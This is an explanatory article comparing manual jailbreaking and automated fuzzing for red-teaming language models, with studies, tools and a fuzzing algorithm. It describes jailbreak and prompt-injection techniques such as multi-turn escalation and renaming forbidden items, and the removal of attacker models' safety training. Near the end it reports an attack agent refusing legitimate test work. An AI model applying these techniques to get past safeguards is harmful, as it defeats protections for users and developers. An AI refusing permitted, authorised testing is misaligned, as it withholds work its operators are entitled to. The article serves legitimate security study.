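# Manual prompts and automated fuzzing in red-teaming language models: what each finds, and which tools are permitted

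## What does red-teaming a language model involve, by hand or by machine?

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it, with permission, to find its failures before other people do. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents run on language models. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and companies that build products on those models add their own instructions and filters. A red team is a group of people who look for inputs that get past these defences. The target is the model they attack, or the application around it. An engagement is one agreed project with a stated scope, period and client, and its rules of engagement are the written terms for what testers may attack, how, and within what limits.

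*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines red-teaming as probing a language model adversarially for harmful outputs, by manual or automated methods, and then updating the model to avoid them. Testers can write every prompt themselves or leave much of the work to software. Sending prompts is only one part of an engagement. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, sets out eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation.

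### What testers look for

A red team starts from a threat model, which describes the system, the ways it could fail and the people who might make it fail. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a company assistant that can read and send email. An attacker could send it a message with hidden instructions to pass on company data. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker, who need not start a conversation with the model, places instructions in material it reads so that it acts against its user or operator.

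In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks by users from attacks by third parties, but its terms can be confusing. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in an email or web page, and "direct prompt injection" for instructions that a user types to override those of the application's designer.

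Data leakage means revealing private text from the training data, documents the application can consult, or the designer's hidden instructions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) got a chatbot to repeat passages it had memorised in training and to offer real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details.

Some failures occur without an attacker, as in CSET's second example, where a general chatbot gives false legal advice to somebody who asks in good faith. Bias can also appear in ordinary use, but it usually takes many replies to show, whereas a single transcript is enough to demonstrate a jailbreak. Perez and colleagues had to average over many inputs to find groups of people whom their chatbot discussed more offensively than others, and software is useful for testing at that volume.

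### How this differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies. Every model gets the same list, which makes models easy to compare. A red team bases each new prompt on the last reply, so two models may face quite different attacks.

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same defence. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tried to make language models safer by putting 14 sample conversations at the start of the models' prompts to show them how to be helpful, honest and harmless. Their earlier static evaluations had suggested that this worked. But when people attacked the models live, those given the sample conversations were not significantly harder to break than the plain ones.

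In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness of fixed tests. A developer who knows the test prompts can change how the model behaves on them without fixing the underlying flaw. An adaptive tester is harder to prepare for, but a failed attack still proves little. Perez and colleagues note that if no test case draws out a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. It doesn't show how the model would respond to prompts that nobody thought of.

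### Where the methods came from

Fuzzing began in ordinary software testing. A computer scientist had logged in from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain put stray characters into his commands. He expected the noise, but he and his colleagues were surprised that it crashed programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this systematically in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. Their program, fuzz, generated random characters, which scripts fed to 88 standard programs on several versions of the UNIX operating system. After each run, the script checked for the file that a crashing program leaves behind. They could crash between 25 and 33 percent of the programs on any version they tried. They presented the method as an inexpensive complement to existing tests. A journal published the paper in December 1990.

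Fuzz testing is easy to automate because the verdict is simple. In UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise, however senseless its output. A language model that gives out dangerous instructions returns fluent text and keeps running, so a judge has to check the reply and decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model.

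At first, people wrote the prompts and judged the replies. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist and sexually charged tweets, and researchers later began paying crowdworkers to provoke chatbots before release. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset from 2021, held about 5,000 such conversations. In 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, automated both tasks. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model that labels text as offensive or not) flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 percent. Later that year Ganguli and colleagues published the results of a much larger manual effort, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. About 50 of those workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks.

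### Why access decides which tools can run

Testers with black-box access can only send inputs and see the replies, like an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot. White-box access also lets them inspect the model itself, including its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. They can then compute gradients, which measure how a result would shift if each number behind it changed slightly. An attack program can use gradients to work out which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden reply more likely. Without them, the program has to try changes and see what comes back.

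Grey-box access lies between the two. A common example is a service that reveals the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. Casper and colleagues sorted the main techniques by the least access that each one requires:

| What testers need | What they can then run |
|---|---|
| Queries and replies only | Manual attacks, stored test sets, search without gradients, attacks first worked out on another model |
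| Next-word probabilities | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| Gradients, weights or activations (the model's intermediate values) | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the model's internal values |
| Permission to train the model further | Fine-tuning, which can bring out harmful abilities the model does not normally show |

A team that has only a product's chat window therefore cannot run a gradient-based tool against it, even if the rules of engagement permit it. Testers can instead compute an attack on a model whose weights anyone may download and then send the result to the closed model. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks carry over this way. Developers can also let outsiders run gradient computations through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

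Researchers disagree about how much black-box testing is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, since replies are concrete evidence about the particular system. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit, because there are far too many possible inputs to cover and an outsider cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. The two positions are compatible. A jailbreak found through the chat window is a real failure that a user could reproduce, provided the testers had the same version and filters as the public. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because an attacker with more access or patience might have succeeded.

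### From typing to autonomous agents

Red-teaming can be fully manual, fully automated or anything in between. Every attack involves composing a prompt, sending it, judging the reply and deciding what to try next. Software can do any of these steps while people do the rest.

| Form of attack | Who composes | Who sends | Who judges | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | Person | Person | Person | Person |
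| Person with a model's help | Model suggests, person chooses and edits | Person | Person | Person |
| Scanner (a script with stored prompts) | People, in advance | Script | Rule or model | Nobody; the script works through its list |
| Fuzzer | People write the starting prompts, software alters them | Software | Usually a rule or model | Software, which keeps the variants that do well |
| Attacker model | Model | Software | Usually another model | Attacker model, from the judge's verdict |
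| Attack agent | Agent, or tools it selects | Agent | Agent or a separate model | Agent, towards a goal that a person has set |

Red-teaming in the Anthropic study was mostly manual. Each crowdworker wrote down a plan of attack and held a conversation with the model. After every turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues also used a trained model to score the replies for harmlessness, so the judging was partly automated.

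A model can help a tester without contacting the target system itself. Of the 23 resources that CSET surveyed, five could assist testers, for instance by generating prompts, but could not contact the target, so a person had to submit each prompt. The target's operator might not be able to tell from the logs that the tester had help.

A scanner sends prompts to the model automatically. CSET's example is garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that runs a ready-made set of attacks against a model and can report how many worked. Garak is used for red-teaming but built like a benchmark, so it can't follow up on a promising reply. Other software has no fixed level of automation. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a framework for running tests, but the team supplies its own prompts and code, so what it automates depends on what the team builds.

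*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design for red-teaming with an attacker model. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and an evaluator judges the exchange. The attacker then uses that verdict to revise the attack and tries again.

Perez and colleagues' half a million questions came from a model that received no feedback from the classifier, and 3.7 percent of them drew an offensive reply. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to maximise the classifier's score, the share rose above 40 percent in the most aggressive setting. But the questions became much less varied, because the training led the model to repeat one successful line of questioning, and 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible".

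An attack agent makes more of the decisions than an attacker model, which revises prompts within a procedure that a person has programmed. The agent receives a goal in plain language, chooses which attacks to run and in what order, and reports its findings.

Even when red-teaming runs with no human in the loop, human judgement has usually gone into it beforehand. In the DeepMind study, the classifier was trained to recognise offensive language using the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, which crowdworkers had helped to produce, and a researcher wrote the short prompt that started the question-writing model off. Of the four jobs, toolmakers seem to automate judging most readily. Over half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used AI to score replies, and none explicitly provided for a person to do it.

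### The technique and the means of running it

A technique is what a prompt does to the target model, such as giving it a character to play, encoding a request, or translating the request into a language that the safety training hardly covered. The literature often conflates the technique with who or what writes and sends the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues list role-play, encoding and translation under "manual methods", although a short script can encode or translate a thousand prompts as easily as one. According to Purpura and colleagues, role-play has also proved relatively effective inside PAIR, an automated system in which one model attacks another. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025), a conference tutorial that recommends a mixture of manual and automatic work, makes the distinction clearer by listing attack strategies separately from automatic approaches and tools.

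Crescendo is an attack that can be run by hand or by machine. The attacker opens with harmless questions and builds on the answers, turn by turn, until the model produces something it would have refused at the start. Vassilev and colleagues report that it began as a manual attack and that its inventors then automated it by having another language model write the questions. The technique is the same either way, but a person running it by hand gets through far fewer conversations in a day.

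Gradient-based attacks are the main exception, but only in how the prompt is composed. They often produce strings of characters with no readable meaning, which nobody could find by hand. Once a program has found such a string, anybody can paste it into a chat window. A rule that forbids "automated tools" would need to specify whether it covers attacks that software composed and a person sent.

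## How do people write attacks by hand, and what do they find and miss?

In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) describe in detail how people attack language models by hand. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and asked them to share their screens and attack a model during the call. They sought out the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks. Some participants worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, so formal engagements may run differently.

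### The working loop

The tester starts with a request the model is supposed to refuse and a guess about why it refuses. The tester can replace words that may be setting off a filter, or try a story or workplace setting if the request may sound hostile. The model's reply gives some idea of whether the guess was right.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues from the company Scale AI, includes comments from testers that show how they reasoned. One defence made the model lapse into gibberish when it began to produce forbidden material. A tester noticed that particular words triggered the gibberish and asked innocent questions to find out which ones. The tester then started a new conversation, gave the forbidden things harmless names, and asked the real question using those names. Another tester concluded that this defence reacted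 to the model's replies more than to the user's prompts, so the trick was to control how the model worded its answer.

Many attacks build up over several turns. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips. He began by asking how to get more paper clips, then asked for a thousand tons, then a million, and kept going. Earlier turns can also get in the way. Another interviewee complained that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only fix was to delete turns until they were gone. Some of Scale AI's testers found it hard to get a model to comply after it had refused once. One of them asked about harmless subjects, such as sheep in New Zealand, between attempts, but didn't know whether this helped.

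Experienced testers rely heavily on intuition to choose what to try next. Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including encoded text, persuasion, invented worlds and asking the model for ideas. Most interviewees outside professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. The prompts stopped working because developers kept changing the models, and specific techniques often went out of date sooner than the strategies behind them.

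Most interviewees had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should have one. Hobbyists can manage without these records, but a red-teaming client needs the exact conversation and settings to reproduce a failure and check the fix.

### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

Li and colleagues tested whether defences that had held up against automated attacks would also hold up against skilled people. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B. Most of the testers had already tested at least three leading models before release. The testers worked through a chat window and could not see inside the model.

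Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier attempt. A third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Successful attacks also had to pass a final check by GPT-4o, which made the human results more conservative.

For comparison, the researchers ran six attack tools, each of which tried to break the model in a single turn. They also combined the tools' results, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The table gives the share of the 240 requests that each approach broke.

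| Defence | People | Best single tool | Six tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' tests | Not run |

The study's headline claim is that people exceeded a 70 percent success rate against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. This holds for LAT and CYGNET, although the CYGNET figures come from separate tests and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. People fell well short of 70 percent against RR, and the combined automated tools came close to 70 percent against DERTA. The researchers removed sensitive material and published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 per conversation.

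The human testers had many turns and the automated tools had one, so the results don't show that people are better attackers than machines. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.62 percent took more than one turn. The testers could also choose how random the model's replies should be, and they had a time limit rather than a fixed number of steps. Two of the tools had the advantage of using the model's weights and gradients.

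Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of human skill from the effect of a longer conversation, because they had neither people restricted to one turn nor automated tools allowed several. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates over a conversation, because its code was not yet available. They say their results don't establish that human red-teaming is superior. The results do show that a defence can stop single prompts and still fail in a longer conversation.

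Automated attacks have since become much better at using several turns. *HarmNet* (2025) reports success rates of 98.4 percent on Llama 3 8B, 94.8 percent on GPT-4o and 68.6 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The defences in the Scale AI study were built on Llama 3 8B, but the 98.4 percent is for the model without them, so it can't be compared with the human results. Still, these rates mean the 2024 study is no longer a good reason to think software can't conduct a multi-turn attack.

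Extra turns don't guarantee success. *GRAF* (2025) tested an older multi-turn method, CoA, on HarmBench and found that it succeeded on an average of 10.3 percent of requests across six models, against 6.2 percent for a single-turn fuzzer, when a model judged the replies. When every reply without an explicit refusal phrase counted as a success, the averages rose to 83.3 and 27.0 percent. *GRAF*'s own multi-turn method beat both under the model judge, so how an attacker uses the turns matters.

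### How much testers differ

Public competitions attract far more people than a company could hire. Gray Swan (2024), a company that runs such contests, counted 631 participants, about 100,000 attempts and 10,000 submitted jailbreaks against 25 models in its first event. A contest can therefore produce a lot of testing in a few weeks, but these totals don't show whether the successes came from a few experts or from participants in general.

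*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives better evidence on individual skill. It analyses a ten-day contest with 11 tasks that asked players to make AI applications reveal protected data or misjudge their inputs. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11.

Only 42 percent of the people who registered solved the easiest task, though some of the rest may never have tried. The rate among active players was 98 percent, which can make the task look easier than it was, because Bozdemir and colleagues define an active player as somebody who solved at least one task. That rate excludes anybody who tried and failed at everything.

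The final task, which required several steps to get round an application's access controls, separated the players much more sharply. Of the 124 who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the final one. Another 46 players with fewer solves attempted it, and one succeeded. The typical active player solved ten of the 11 tasks, which suggests that many people can get past simple defences and far fewer can get past layered ones, more than it suggests the split Bozdemir and colleagues describe between an elite and a long tail of weaker players. A client who hires two or three testers therefore needs to know how they have done on hard targets.

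*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces and other settings. Just over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent, but every one of the 22 models behind the agents failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

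### What people find

People can recognise a failure that nobody asked them to look for. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees was testing a counselling chatbot and told it about some ordinary personal problems. It replied that the tester should probably commit suicide. The tester had not set out to get that answer, and a program that only checks replies to a list of forbidden requests would not have been designed to hold that conversation.

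Scale AI's testers had been asked to get harmful answers, but several also reported that the defences made the models unpleasant to use. One pointed out that the gibberish defence could ruin the answer to a harmless question, such as what doctors do, because the reply might mention disease. Customers would notice that problem quickly, but a HarmBench success rate doesn't measure it.

People also use what they know about a situation. Whether a remark is bullying can depend on who is speaking and what happened earlier. Li and colleagues found that the automated tools had more trouble than people with some kinds of request, including harassment. A tester who knows an extremist group's coded language can check whether the model understands it too, and can recognise hateful replies that might seem polite to someone unfamiliar with the group.

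People who write attacks by hand can also find new ways in. The organisers of the ten-day contest built a stored-review feature into the final task as part of the intended route to the answer, but some teams solved the task without it. A testing script written around the intended route could have missed the one those teams took. Against LAT, one Scale AI tester found that a favourite trick, asking the model to pretend that everything meant its opposite, had almost stopped working. The tester then asked for a "trolling" tone and reported that this worked very well.

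### What people miss

People writing attacks by hand rarely produce the meaningless strings that gradient-based attacks generate. Purpura and colleagues note that developers commonly block such strings with filters that detect improbable sequences of words. A manual team therefore learns little about whether those filters work.

People also read too few replies to catch rare failures. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it gives a harmful answer once in every hundred tries on average, a tester who reads ten replies has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The tester would need to read about 300 to have a 95 percent chance. Testers also try too few small changes of wording, because typing hundreds of nearly identical prompts is tedious.

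The gaps caused by testers' languages are more predictable. All of Scale AI's testers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada. Purpura and colleagues cite GPT-4 as a model whose defences attackers could get past in languages with little training data. An English-speaking team could write prompts with a translation program, but would struggle to judge the replies or think of an approach that only a native speaker would try.

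The subjects a team covers also depend on what its members know. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know what specialist knowledge their crowdworkers had. They note that a group of experts chosen to test the image generator DALL·E 2 had raised problems with copyright and trademarks, which Ganguli's team had neither found nor considered. Li and colleagues met a similar limit when trying to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model trained to forget it. Their testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit, and after a total of 240 hours the testers had recovered answers to 51.2 percent of 43 questions. That was twice the share that the six tools recovered together, but it took roughly 11 hours of human work per answer.

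More people don't always produce more varied attacks. Purpura and colleagues, citing the Anthropic study, warn that crowdworkers can fall back on templates, for instance by asking for something mean that begins with a given word and then changing the word. This produces many attacks but covers few new kinds of failure. The pay may have encouraged this, because Anthropic paid most of its workers for each set of five conversations, so someone with a reliable formula could earn the same money in less time.

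Participants in the 2025 agent contest also reused prompts, although most of their successful attacks were tailored to a particular model and task. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one template that attackers could reuse by changing only the harmful request. It worked on 58 percent of the behaviours tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Such a prompt is useful because it exposes a general weakness, but submitting it another 50 times adds little, even if the prize rules reward the number of successful breaks.

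Even a large contest can leave uneven results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest whose organisers tried to select up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with one of 41 forbidden behaviours. Some pairings had fewer than nine, and some had none. An empty pairing might mean the model resisted well or few people had tried. To tell the difference, a team needs to record failed attempts as well as successes.

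### The burden of reading harmful output

Manual testers have to read the output their attacks produce. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare them with content moderators, who also review disturbing material. They argue that red-teaming adds a further strain, because testers must play the attacker and help create the material before they document it. Red-teamers in earlier interviews and press reports described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Confidentiality rules can also make it harder for them to talk about their work.

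It is unclear how common such harm is. Pendse and colleagues rely partly on comparisons with other jobs and on laboratory studies. In one study, people who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the character wasn't real. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, found that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there has been little empirical research on the psychological effects.

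Teams still have enough reason to take precautions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists breaks, mood monitoring, warnings about sensitive content and the right to opt out. It also suggests letting testers choose subjects within their own tolerance, as Anthropic did. That can leave the most upsetting subjects untested, so the engagement lead has to track which subjects testers avoid and either find willing testers for them or report the gap to the client.

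## How do fuzzers and other attack tools work, and what do they find and miss?

A fuzzer automates the small wording changes that human testers soon tire of making. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early fuzzer for language models, based on AFL, a popular fuzzer for ordinary software. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of the paper with new experiments.

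### The fuzzing loop

LLM-Fuzzer works with templates. A template is a piece of text that sets up a scene or a set of rules and leaves a gap for a question the target should refuse. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The researchers fill a pool with seeds, the templates from which all the others will descend. They used 77 that people had written. They left out any that suited only one question and rewrote multi-turn attacks to fit into a single message.
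2. The program selects a template from the pool.
3. It has a language model mutate the template in one of five ways: write a new template in a similar style, blend two templates, add text at the start, shorten the template, or rephrase every sentence.
4. It inserts a test question into the gap.
5. It sends the finished prompt to the target.
6. A judge reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful.
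7. If the reply is harmful, the new template joins the pool, and the program can select and mutate it in turn. Otherwise the program discards it. The loop goes back to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Software fuzzers often change parts of an input at random. That suits structured data but turns a paragraph into nonsense, so Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite their prompt templates. They set it to vary its output, so the same instruction could produce a different template each time.

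Adapting fuzzing to chat models also required different feedback. AFL records code coverage, meaning which parts of a program run in response to each input. It keeps any input that reaches new code, even if nothing crashes, because changing that input further may expose a bug. A chat model provides no comparable signal, because the tester sees only text and much the same code runs whether the model refuses or complies. LLM-Fuzzer instead uses the judge's verdict, with a reward of 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

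This verdict gives much less guidance than coverage does. AFL can build on an input that got halfway to a crash, but a template that nearly worked scores 0, the same as one that failed completely, and the program discards both. Trying each template on many questions helps, because the reward is then the share of questions on which it worked (18 out of 20 earns 0.9), but this takes many more queries.

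Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, as a judge. Four of them spent about three days labelling 7,700 replies for its training and testing. The judge's output matched their labels on 96 percent of the replies held back from training. Any mistakes it makes can misdirect the search.

### Choosing the next template

At step 2 the program could keep choosing the template that has worked best so far, but one it has hardly tried might be better. UCB1, a standard rule for this kind of choice, gives each template a score and selects the highest:

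score = mean success + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried this template, N is the number of tries across all templates, and ln is the natural logarithm. Mean success is the share of the n tries that worked. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries a template more often. Suppose the program has made 100 tries with three templates:

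| Template | Successes | Mean success | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 40 tries | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| B | 22 in 55 tries | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 in 5 tries | 0.00 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

The program tries C next. C has never worked, but five failures are too few to rule it out. If C keeps failing, its score drops below B's after ten more tries. The 2023 version of the fuzzer divides by n + 1, so it can score a template it has never tried, and multiplies the bonus by a constant that sets how much the search favours unfamiliar templates.

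Used alone, UCB1 tends to settle on one successful template and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a tree, with each mutant below the template it came from. The program starts at the top and takes the branch with the best score at each level. At every step, it has a 10 percent chance of stopping early and mutating the template it has reached, which keeps older templates in use. It also reduces the reward for a success by 0.1 for each level of the path, to a minimum of 0.2, so that the search doesn't follow one branch too far.

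Replacing random selection with the UCB1 scoring rule improved results more than adding the tree search did. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on 34 percent of the test questions with random selection, 54 percent with UCB1, and 58 percent with the modified tree search. The tree search result had a standard deviation of about three points over five runs, so its lead over plain UCB1 is small.

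To test whether the fuzzer could improve on its seeds, the researchers chose 100 questions that none of the 77 seeds could break on either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-7B-Chat. With a limit of 500 queries per question, the fuzzer broke an average of 97 questions on GPT-3.5, using about 225 queries per question, and 90 on Llama-2, using about 345. A successful template cost roughly five or six US cents.

Both targets are now several generations old, so these rates don't predict results on current models. Of the other models the researchers tried, their best templates did worst against Gemini 1.0, which was very recent at the time, possibly because Google had red-teamed it heavily. Yu and colleagues also warn that a fuzzer's frequent queries can lead a provider to block the tester.

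### Attacker models, reinforcement learning and gradients

Each round of PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) adds the last prompt, the target's reply and the judge's feedback to the text that the attacker model works from (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*). The model that rewrites templates for LLM-Fuzzer, by contrast, never receives the target's replies.

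TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has the attacker write several revisions at a time. It drops the unpromising ones and builds on the rest, so it can follow several ideas at once, while PAIR follows one. Both methods need only black-box access.

PAIR and TAP only add to the text the attacker model reads, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The attacker writes many prompts, a scoring program rewards the ones that work, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make similar prompts more likely. Once trained, the attacker can produce new attacks without a fresh search for each one. Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model this way.

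Gradient search needs access to a model's weights. The best-known method, GCG, attaches a string of characters to a forbidden request. At each step it uses gradients to find small substitutions in the string that should make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, then tests a batch of them and keeps the best.

GCG runs for 500 steps by default, and Yu and colleagues used that setting when they compared it with their fuzzer. With the usual batch of 512 candidates per step, producing one string takes 256,000 evaluations. These run on the tester's own copy of a model, where the main limit is computing time. Few providers would tolerate that many queries from one tester. The resulting string may not work on the closed model that the tester is targeting. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, templates written by people did better than GCG's strings against commercial models.

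### Ready-made tools

Open-source packages implement many of these methods and differ mainly in how much the tester has to supply. The releases and owners below come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took its release dates from GitHub on 9 November 2026.

| Tool | Owner | Latest release | What it does | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
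| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | Scans a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage | A target and a choice of tests |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) | Provides parts for building attacks, including multi-turn ones | Python code |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | Generates attacks on an application and grades the replies | A configuration file |
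| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.288 (7 November 2026) | Runs evaluations of models and agents | Test material, a scoring method and any attacks |

Garak is the easiest of the four to start with. It pairs sets of attacks with detectors that check the model's replies, and it runs from the command line. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it to developers who have just released an internal chatbot and want to test it on hardware they already own.

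PyRIT gives testers more control. They can combine an attack such as Crescendo or TAP with converters, which change the form of a prompt, and scorers, which grade the reply. PyRIT handles images, audio and video as well as text. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) object that testers need considerable expertise to know which parts to combine. Dheekonda helped create PyRIT, but he and his co-authors now work for Dreadnode, which sells a competing product.

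Developers can set Promptfoo to run whenever they change an application. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, so a client who uses it on an OpenAI model would be testing the model with its developer's own tool. The code is open, so outsiders can check how the tool generates and grades the attacks.

Fuzzing is now often one option inside a larger package. For example, GPTFuzzer is one of more than 45 attacks in Dreadnode's catalogue. Of the 16 tools that Agent Security Index compares, FuzzyAI is the only one it recommends mainly for fuzzing. FuzzyAI's developers had not changed its code since February 2026.

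### Dreadnode's attack agent

Dreadnode built an agent that does the choosing and combining PyRIT leaves to the tester. Given a goal, it sets up the attacker model and the judge, then writes and runs a script. The tester can then ask for a change, such as a multi-turn attack on the same target, without explaining the task again. Besides attacks, the agent has over 450 transforms, which do the same job as PyRIT's converters, and over 130 scorers.

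In a study published in May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues used the agent to attack Meta's Llama Scout, released in April 2025, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and GAP, a relative of TAP that arranges its attempts in a graph. It sent some requests without a transform and changed others by translating them, encoding them or adding a persona. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, and the tester wrote no code.

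The study reports an attack success rate of about 85 percent but does not say exactly what counts as a success. The rate seems to include 152 attacks that the platform itself classed as refusals. Of the 674 attacks, the platform classed 401 (59.5 percent) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. It also listed 573 findings, which is 85 percent of 674. That is 152 more than the 421 full and partial jailbreaks, and the platform rated exactly 152 findings low in severity.

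The rates for the separate methods have a similar problem. The study gives 100 percent for Crescendo and GAP and 96 percent for TAP. If these were shares of the same 674 attacks, the overall rate could not be below 96 percent. They may instead be the share of goals that each method achieved with at least one transform.

Llama Scout also seems to have been a fairly easy target, since attacks without any transform succeeded 80 percent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that an 85 percent success rate on a mid-sized open model is little evidence about current frontier systems. A single model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI both wrote the attacks and judged them, so nobody independently checked the count.

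Dheekonda and colleagues concede that the agent can misunderstand a goal or choose a poor strategy, that automated scorers make mistakes, and that no fixed catalogue covers every attack. Their three hours of testing covered only a few methods and types of harm, and they expect a comprehensive test to take days. They also didn't compare the agent's choices with those of expert testers. The paper's subtitle promises to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but no human testers did the same job, so the paper has no measurement of the time saved.

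Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and attacking new kinds of system. He also said the agent sometimes refuses legitimate test work because the model that runs it classifies the tester's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training refuse to prepare attacks involving subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, which is why the study used Moonshot's model. A client may care most about these subjects, so the team needs to check which goals the agent attempted before reporting that the target resisted them.

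Panfilov and colleagues got 22 open attacker models to stop refusing by training them further on close to 1,500 harmful examples, which removed their safety training. This method requires permission to modify the model, and the team must securely store the resulting model because it has no safeguards.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes another attack agent, which targets other AI agents. In tests on customer-management tasks, the agent typically needed two to five rounds of revision to succeed. No single attack strategy dominated, which supports giving an attack agent a varied set of methods.

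### How good the attacker has to be

A tool that relies on an attacker model can only be as good as that model. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, an attack based on persuasion techniques. They allowed each pairing up to 25 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests from HarmBench. They counted a request as broken if any attempt worked, so their success rates are shares of requests rather than attempts.

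Each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, served as the measure of its general ability. Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their own scores. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell rapidly once a target scored higher than the strongest attacker.

For a single target, the researchers converted success rates and test scores into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate or score as a fraction. They fitted a straight line relating success to the gap in ability between attacker and target. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. Success is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target and drops steeply as the target becomes the more capable of the two.

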